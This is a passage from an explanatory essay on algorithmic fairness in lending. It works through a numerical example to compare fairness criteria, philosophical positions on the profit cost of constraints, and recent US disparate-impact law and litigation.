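They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, but their guarantees for a finite sample require a lot of data. Under their formula, one needs about 860,000 people in the second part alone to be 95% sure that the estimated error is within one percentage point of the truth. That number is enough even in the worst case, so much smaller samples may do. In their experiments, the estimates varied little over five runs.

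Accurate cutoffs are harder to guarantee for minorities. Under demographic parity, the sample size that guarantees one can grow with the inverse fourth power of a group's share, so halving the share can multiply the sample size by 16. The proofs also assume that λ is chosen in advance, but the halving search chooses it from the data. Sharma and colleagues suggest using a fixed list of values for λ to avoid this mismatch.

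The larger problem is that correct scores are rarely available. For the Adult data, Sharma and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression, and their proofs do not cover the errors in such scores. Even errors that average out can make the frontier look too good. Suppose that, of the 60 applicants with a true score of 0.5, a model scored half at 0.4 and half at 0.6. The formula would then give 24 expected mistakes among them instead of 30, and the estimated accuracy would rise from 71% to 74%, which no rule could achieve.

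Scores can also be calibrated but uninformative, which makes the frontier look worse than it is. If a lender scored all applicants at their group's base rate, the formula would give an accuracy of 59%, even though the lender could reach 71% using the information in its actual files.

On the Adult data and in most other tests, the frontier that Sharma and colleagues estimated was at least as good as the classifiers they compared it with. The exception was MIFPO, which also tries to compute the limit from scores. In almost all cases, its estimate of the lowest possible error under demographic parity was below theirs. They attribute this to MIFPO's different objective, which does not have to match the true frontier. Two estimates of the best achievable rule can therefore disagree even when they use the same scores.

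## Does the decision-maker's loss count against a fairness constraint?

Knowing the exact loss would not settle whether to impose a constraint. When the lender in the running example adopts demographic parity, its earnings fall from 35 to 27.5, and 30 more people in group B get loans. Some philosophers and statisticians object to these loans because the lender refuses people in group A who are just as likely to repay. Others think lost profit has no special moral weight and that what matters is how the decisions affect applicants.

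### The case for one threshold

Anyone who decides under uncertainty will make mistakes, and Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that a fair procedure gives the risk of a mistake its proper weight for each person. The threshold expresses that weight, so if mistakes are equally bad for people in both groups, both should face the same threshold. Miscalibrated scores, such as COMPAS scores that overstate women's risk relative to men's, violate this requirement even when the cutoff looks uniform.

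Long argues that unequal error rates are no such violation, using the example of a teacher with two classes. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each class are correct. Two of the 20 students who deserved an A in the first class therefore get a B, compared with four of the 10 in the second. Long concludes that those four can complain about their grades but can't call the unequal error rates unfair, because they have no reason to wish they had been in the other class, where the teacher would have read their papers in the same way.

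The same reasoning applies to a person in B who would repay but has a score of 0.5, since the lender would refuse that person in A too. But this reasoning assumes that people's files would look the same if they belonged to the other group. If credit bureaus collected less information about people in B, some of them would have had a score of 0.8 in A, and would have good reason to prefer being in A. Long accepts that people can object to a calibrated procedure that is less accurate than it could be, or to one chosen to disadvantage their group.

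Requiring equal error rates can also lead to odd recommendations. Long imagines a programme that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. A false positive is then someone who receives the money but isn't at risk of rearrest, and Black defendants in Broward County would have proportionally more false positives. To equalize the rates, the programme would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants to receive the money.

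Long overstates one step by claiming that, under a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.55, while half of a second group have 0.8 and half have 0.2. The first group has the higher base rate, but if the threshold is between 0.55 and 0.8, the lender approves nobody in it, so its false positive rate is zero, compared with 0.2 in the second group.

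Long thinks equal opportunity seems fair to so many people because they have a different case in mind. If a lender knew which 100 applicants would repay but had money for only 80 loans, it should give each of those applicants the same chance of a loan. The actual lender doesn't know who will repay, and can equalize those chances only by treating people with the same score differently.

In an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors judge rules by their consequences, an approach that need not favour a single threshold. They consider a college that wants its students to be both well prepared and diverse. Several popular definitions of fairness almost always lead to an admissions policy that another policy beats on both counts. One definition requires the college to admit all applicants with equal probability, whatever their qualifications.

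Demographic parity does better than this in the lending example. A lender willing to give up between 0.25 and 1 for each extra loan in B would choose the same rule even without a constraint. Equalized odds does worse, because without it the lender could make the same 37.8 loans in B, keep all its loans in A, and earn 30.6 instead of 27.9. Sufficiency reduces both the lender's earnings and its lending in B.

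### Coins and people

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) tests the criteria on a case where the predictions seem perfectly fair. People in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the predictor uses only the labels.

Replacing each person's score with a coin that has the same chance of heads turns the lending example into such a case. Room A has 50 people with a 0.8 chance of heads, 30 with 0.5 and 20 with 0.2, and room B has 20, 30 and 50. A predictor that calls heads for every coin above 0.6 identifies 68% of the people who get heads in A and 39% in B, but nobody in B seems to have a complaint. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

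Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2022) reply in *People Are Not Coins* that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a prediction about a person usually comes from data about other people. An applicant's score of 0.5 means half the people with similar files repaid. Someone chose which facts went into those files, and other facts might have separated the people who repaid from those who defaulted.

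This reply limits what Hedden's example can show about lending, because a lender might have been able to improve on its predictions by collecting more data, while nobody could predict the coin flips better than by using the labels. The reply also shows why calibration is not enough, since calibrated scores can still leave out useful information, but it does not prove that error rates must be equal.

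### Unequal errors as a warning

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns what the decision-maker does. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She considers a difference in this ratio between groups a reason to suspect unfairness, though not unfair in itself.

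Under the lender's unconstrained rule, A has 10 wrong approvals and 19 wrong refusals, while B has 4 and 25. An investigator would find that the lender weighs a default at 1.5 in both groups and that the difference comes from the mix of scores, although the errors make the lender look more afraid of defaults in B. Hellman's test would still be useful if the investigator then asked why so few people in B have high scores.

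The lender could equalize the ratios by approving 12 more people in B with a score of 0.5, which would lower its utility by 3. Both groups would then have 10 wrong approvals and 19 wrong refusals. Demographic parity goes further and reverses the imbalance in B, with 19 wrong approvals and 10 wrong refusals.

### Base-rate tracking

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking*, Benjamin Eva (2022) proposes another criterion, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. A predictor that gave A and B average scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would violate it, because the gap between the scores would be 0.4 while the gap between the base rates is only 0.18.

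Calibrated scores always meet this criterion, because each group's average score equals its base rate. Other scores can meet it too. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave the difference between the groups unchanged, but the lender would overestimate everyone. Giving all members of a group the same score would also pass, but it would hide every difference between them. If an injustice produced the base-rate gap, scores that track the gap perpetuate the injustice.

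Base-rate tracking also can't settle the dispute over the lost 7.5, because it applies to the scores, and the lender uses the same scores under every rule. One could extend it to decisions by requiring a selection gap of 18 percentage points instead of 30. That would mean 12 more loans in B, the same change that equalizes Hellman's ratios in this example.

### Whose utility counts?

The lender's threshold of 0.6 reflects its own profits and losses, but Long's argument requires a threshold that properly weighs the interests of the people affected. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests. For example, economists use the outcome test to find profits that an employer misses by holding one group to a stricter standard, and they treat those missed profits as a sign of unfairness.

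In one of Kasy's examples, a company's algorithm passes over Black employees for promotion because it predicts they will have children or elderly relatives to care for. An economist finds no discrimination because the algorithm maximizes profit. In another example, a university that admits minority students with lower predicted grades fails an audit for bias. Building on earlier work with Rediet Abebe, Kasy would instead ask how the decisions affect people's welfare and give more weight to those who are worse off.

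Kasy also argues that the leading definitions of fairness nearly hold whenever profits are nearly maximal, so they only appear to conflict with profit. This is true of equalized odds when the lender has perfect foresight. But when the lender's scores are imperfect, the most profitable rule violates nearly every constraint, and demographic parity would cost the lender 18 even with perfect foresight.

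To see what Kasy's question changes, suppose a borrower gains 1 by repaying a loan and loses 0.5 by defaulting. The table gives the total expected gain for the 100 applicants in each group.

| Rule | Lender's earnings | Gain in A | Gain in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 35 | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| FOR parity | 30.5 | 39.5 | 14 | 25.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 29.1 | 35 | 19.9 | 15.1 |
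| Sufficiency | 28.6 | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Equalized odds | 27.9 | 31.3 | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Demographic parity | 27.5 | 35 | 21.5 | 13.5 |

Demographic parity transfers 7.5 from the lender to group B. Someone who valued the lender's money and the applicants' welfare equally would be indifferent, and anyone who gave B more weight would support the constraint. These conclusions depend on how a default affects the borrower. If a default reduced the borrower's welfare by 1, the 30 extra loans would bring B no gain on average, and a larger reduction would make them harmful.

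Wilms and Heitz use a framework by Baumann, Hertweck, Loi and Heitz (2023) that allows for several views of how benefits should be distributed:

- An egalitarian wants the smallest difference between groups, and among these rules would choose equalized odds.
- A follower of the maximin principle looks only at the worse-off group, and would choose demographic parity.
- A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse-off group. If gains in B counted double, demographic parity would again come first.
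- A sufficientarian wants every group to reach some minimum. If that minimum were 15, the lender could meet it with four more loans to people in B with a score of 0.5, at a cost of only 1.

None of these principles counts the lender's earnings, but somebody bears the loss. Shareholders might absorb it, or the lender might charge borrowers more. To recover 7.5 under demographic parity, the lender would need about 0.11 more from each of the 71 people who repay, most of whom are in A. When the decision-maker is a court, the loss may fall on victims of crime. In the Broward estimate by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the loss was additional violent offences, which are much harder to dismiss than lost profit.

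### The levelling-down objection

In the table, groups A and B both gain less under equalized odds than under demographic parity, but an egalitarian who ranks rules only by the difference between groups still prefers equalized odds. Philosophers raise the levelling-down objection against this kind of view. If equality matters in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it benefits nobody.

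Sufficiency is even worse in this example. It takes loans away from about 13 people in B with a score of 0.8, about ten of whom would have repaid. The lender loses 6.4, B's gain falls from 14 to 5, and nobody in A benefits. A refusal now carries the same information in both groups, which might help people from B when they apply elsewhere, but another lender with the same break-even score would still refuse them because refused applicants in B would repay at a rate of only 0.38. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also questions whether constraints are appropriate when they make some subgroups significantly worse off.

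An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, so a rule can be better for equality and worse overall. That answers the objection in theory but gives a regulator no reason to impose such a rule.

The levelling-down objection is weaker when places are scarce. If the lender has capital for only 70 loans, parity moves 15 loans from A to B. People in A still lose, but people in B gain, so this is redistribution and not levelling down. Refusing people in A can also help B indirectly if it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on B, as Hardt and colleagues hoped.

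### Does it matter why the base rates differ?

If the gap in base rates comes from errors in the lender's records, the measured loss may not be real, and a constraint can even raise the lender's earnings. The moral dispute is about cases where the groups' base rates really differ.

A loan to someone with a score of 0.5 loses the lender 0.25 on average, whether the low score comes from bad luck, poor choices or past discrimination. One can therefore argue that lenders should treat applicants the same whatever the cause, and that governments should address injustice by other means. Long comes close to this view, but insists that the scores must predict the right outcome. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a score calibrated for rearrest is miscalibrated for reoffending. Long would correct the score and leave the false positive rates unequal. He suspects that the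 fairest choice is usually to abolish pretrial detention.

Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse by acting on its effects. Suppose employers have discriminated against people in B, who therefore have saved less and default more often. A lender that refuses them loans adds to the harm, even if it had no part in the discrimination.

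This is a reason to help the victims of discrimination, who may not be the people a group constraint helps. Under demographic parity, the lender approves everyone in B with a score of 0.5 and nobody with 0.2. If discrimination did the most damage to people with the lowest scores, they get no loans, while some of the people with a score of 0.5 may never have suffered discrimination. Kasy likewise wants policymakers to consider inequality within groups as well as between them.

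Who should pay also depends on what caused the gap. If society is responsible, it seems arbitrary to charge the cost to whichever lender the applicants approach. A government could instead pay the lender 0.25 for each of the 30 loans, for a total of 7.5. If the lender's own past decisions helped create the gap, it has a weaker claim to compensation.

### What the statistics leave out

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) doubts that we can learn much about justice from any of these statistics. If COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still have asked whether a state may jail someone for a crime they might commit. Narayanan thinks fairness metrics can help diagnose a discriminatory system but should never serve as constraints.

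For example, vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool scored a candidate much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scores people at random could treat all groups equally and still demean everyone who has to perform for it. Employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid jobs, and no metric for a single system can detect that pattern.

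Narayanan puts more emphasis on explanations, appeals and other protections for individuals. A Dutch system that wrongly accused people of welfare fraud caused great harm partly because they had no way to appeal, and the resulting scandal brought down the government.

An appeal process could help in the lending example too. Suppose applicants with a score of 0.5 could submit further evidence that showed exactly who would repay. The lender would make 15 more good loans in each group, and its earnings would rise from 35 to 65, before the cost of hearing the appeals. The selection gap would still be 30 percentage points. An auditor who measured only demographic parity would see no improvement, although 30 more people would have loans they could repay.

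But someone still has to choose a rule once the appeals are over, and the frontier shows how much utility the decision-maker loses under each one. As Narayanan says, deciding how far to go is a political question. A regulator can answer it better knowing that closing the last 12 points of the selection gap lowers utility by 3 points than knowing only that a trade-off exists.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

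American law weighs a decision-maker's loss under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1971. Under this doctrine, a policy can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. A plaintiff first shows that the policy causes a disparity. The defendant can then justify the policy by a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a policy that meets the same need with less disparity.

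The frontier is relevant to this last step. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of 0.5 or more, earning 20 with a selection gap of 30 points. A rule with no gap could earn 27.5, so a better alternative exists. A lender that already uses the most profitable rule is in a stronger position. Any reduction in its gap lowers its earnings, so the case depends on how much loss the law requires it to accept.

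However, the rules on this frontier use a different cutoff for each group. Refusing someone in A while approving someone in B with the same score may be direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had declined to promote white firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact suit over its promotion tests.

For a lender that may not use group membership, the relevant frontier consists of group-blind rules. If it knows only the scores, it loses least by narrowing the gap through random refusals of people with a score of 0.8, which loses it 1.17 per percentage point instead of 0.25. The lender that now earns 20 with a gap of 30 points could still earn the same with a gap of 17 points by approving 57% of the people who score 0.8 and nobody else.

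Removing group membership from the data does not fully resolve the legal problem, because a well-trained model can reproduce separate group cutoffs from other information. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should then treat the model as direct discrimination too. If it does, the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination becomes hard to apply, because the training that reduces the disparity also produces the forbidden cutoffs.

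### US disparate-impact law since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it tells federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending investigations and lawsuits. An executive order cannot change statutes or court precedents, but agencies have since rewritten many of their own rules:

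- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports.
- In January 2026, the housing department proposed to withdraw its rules on disparate impact. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then have to decide, without guidance from the agency's rules, when such claims can succeed.
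- In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* states that the federal law against credit discrimination does not recognize disparate-impact liability.
- In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating unintended disparities in schools as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

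The CFPB's final rule matters more for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans than for mortgages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows such claims.

The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. If A and B were racial groups, the lender could not set up such a programme for the 30 people in B with a score of 0.5, even if it was willing to lose the 7.5.

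State law can still be stricter than federal law. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields. The same month, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) described the industry's argument that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids. The lending example gives this argument some support, since narrowing the gap costs more than four times as much without group cutoffs as with them. The argument is weaker for lenders whose current rules are far from the group-blind frontier.

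On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the CFPB over its new fair lending rule. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in $2 billion more a year if Black customers had the same access to financial products as white customers. That figure is revenue, so it doesn't show whether lenders would earn more after defaults and other costs.
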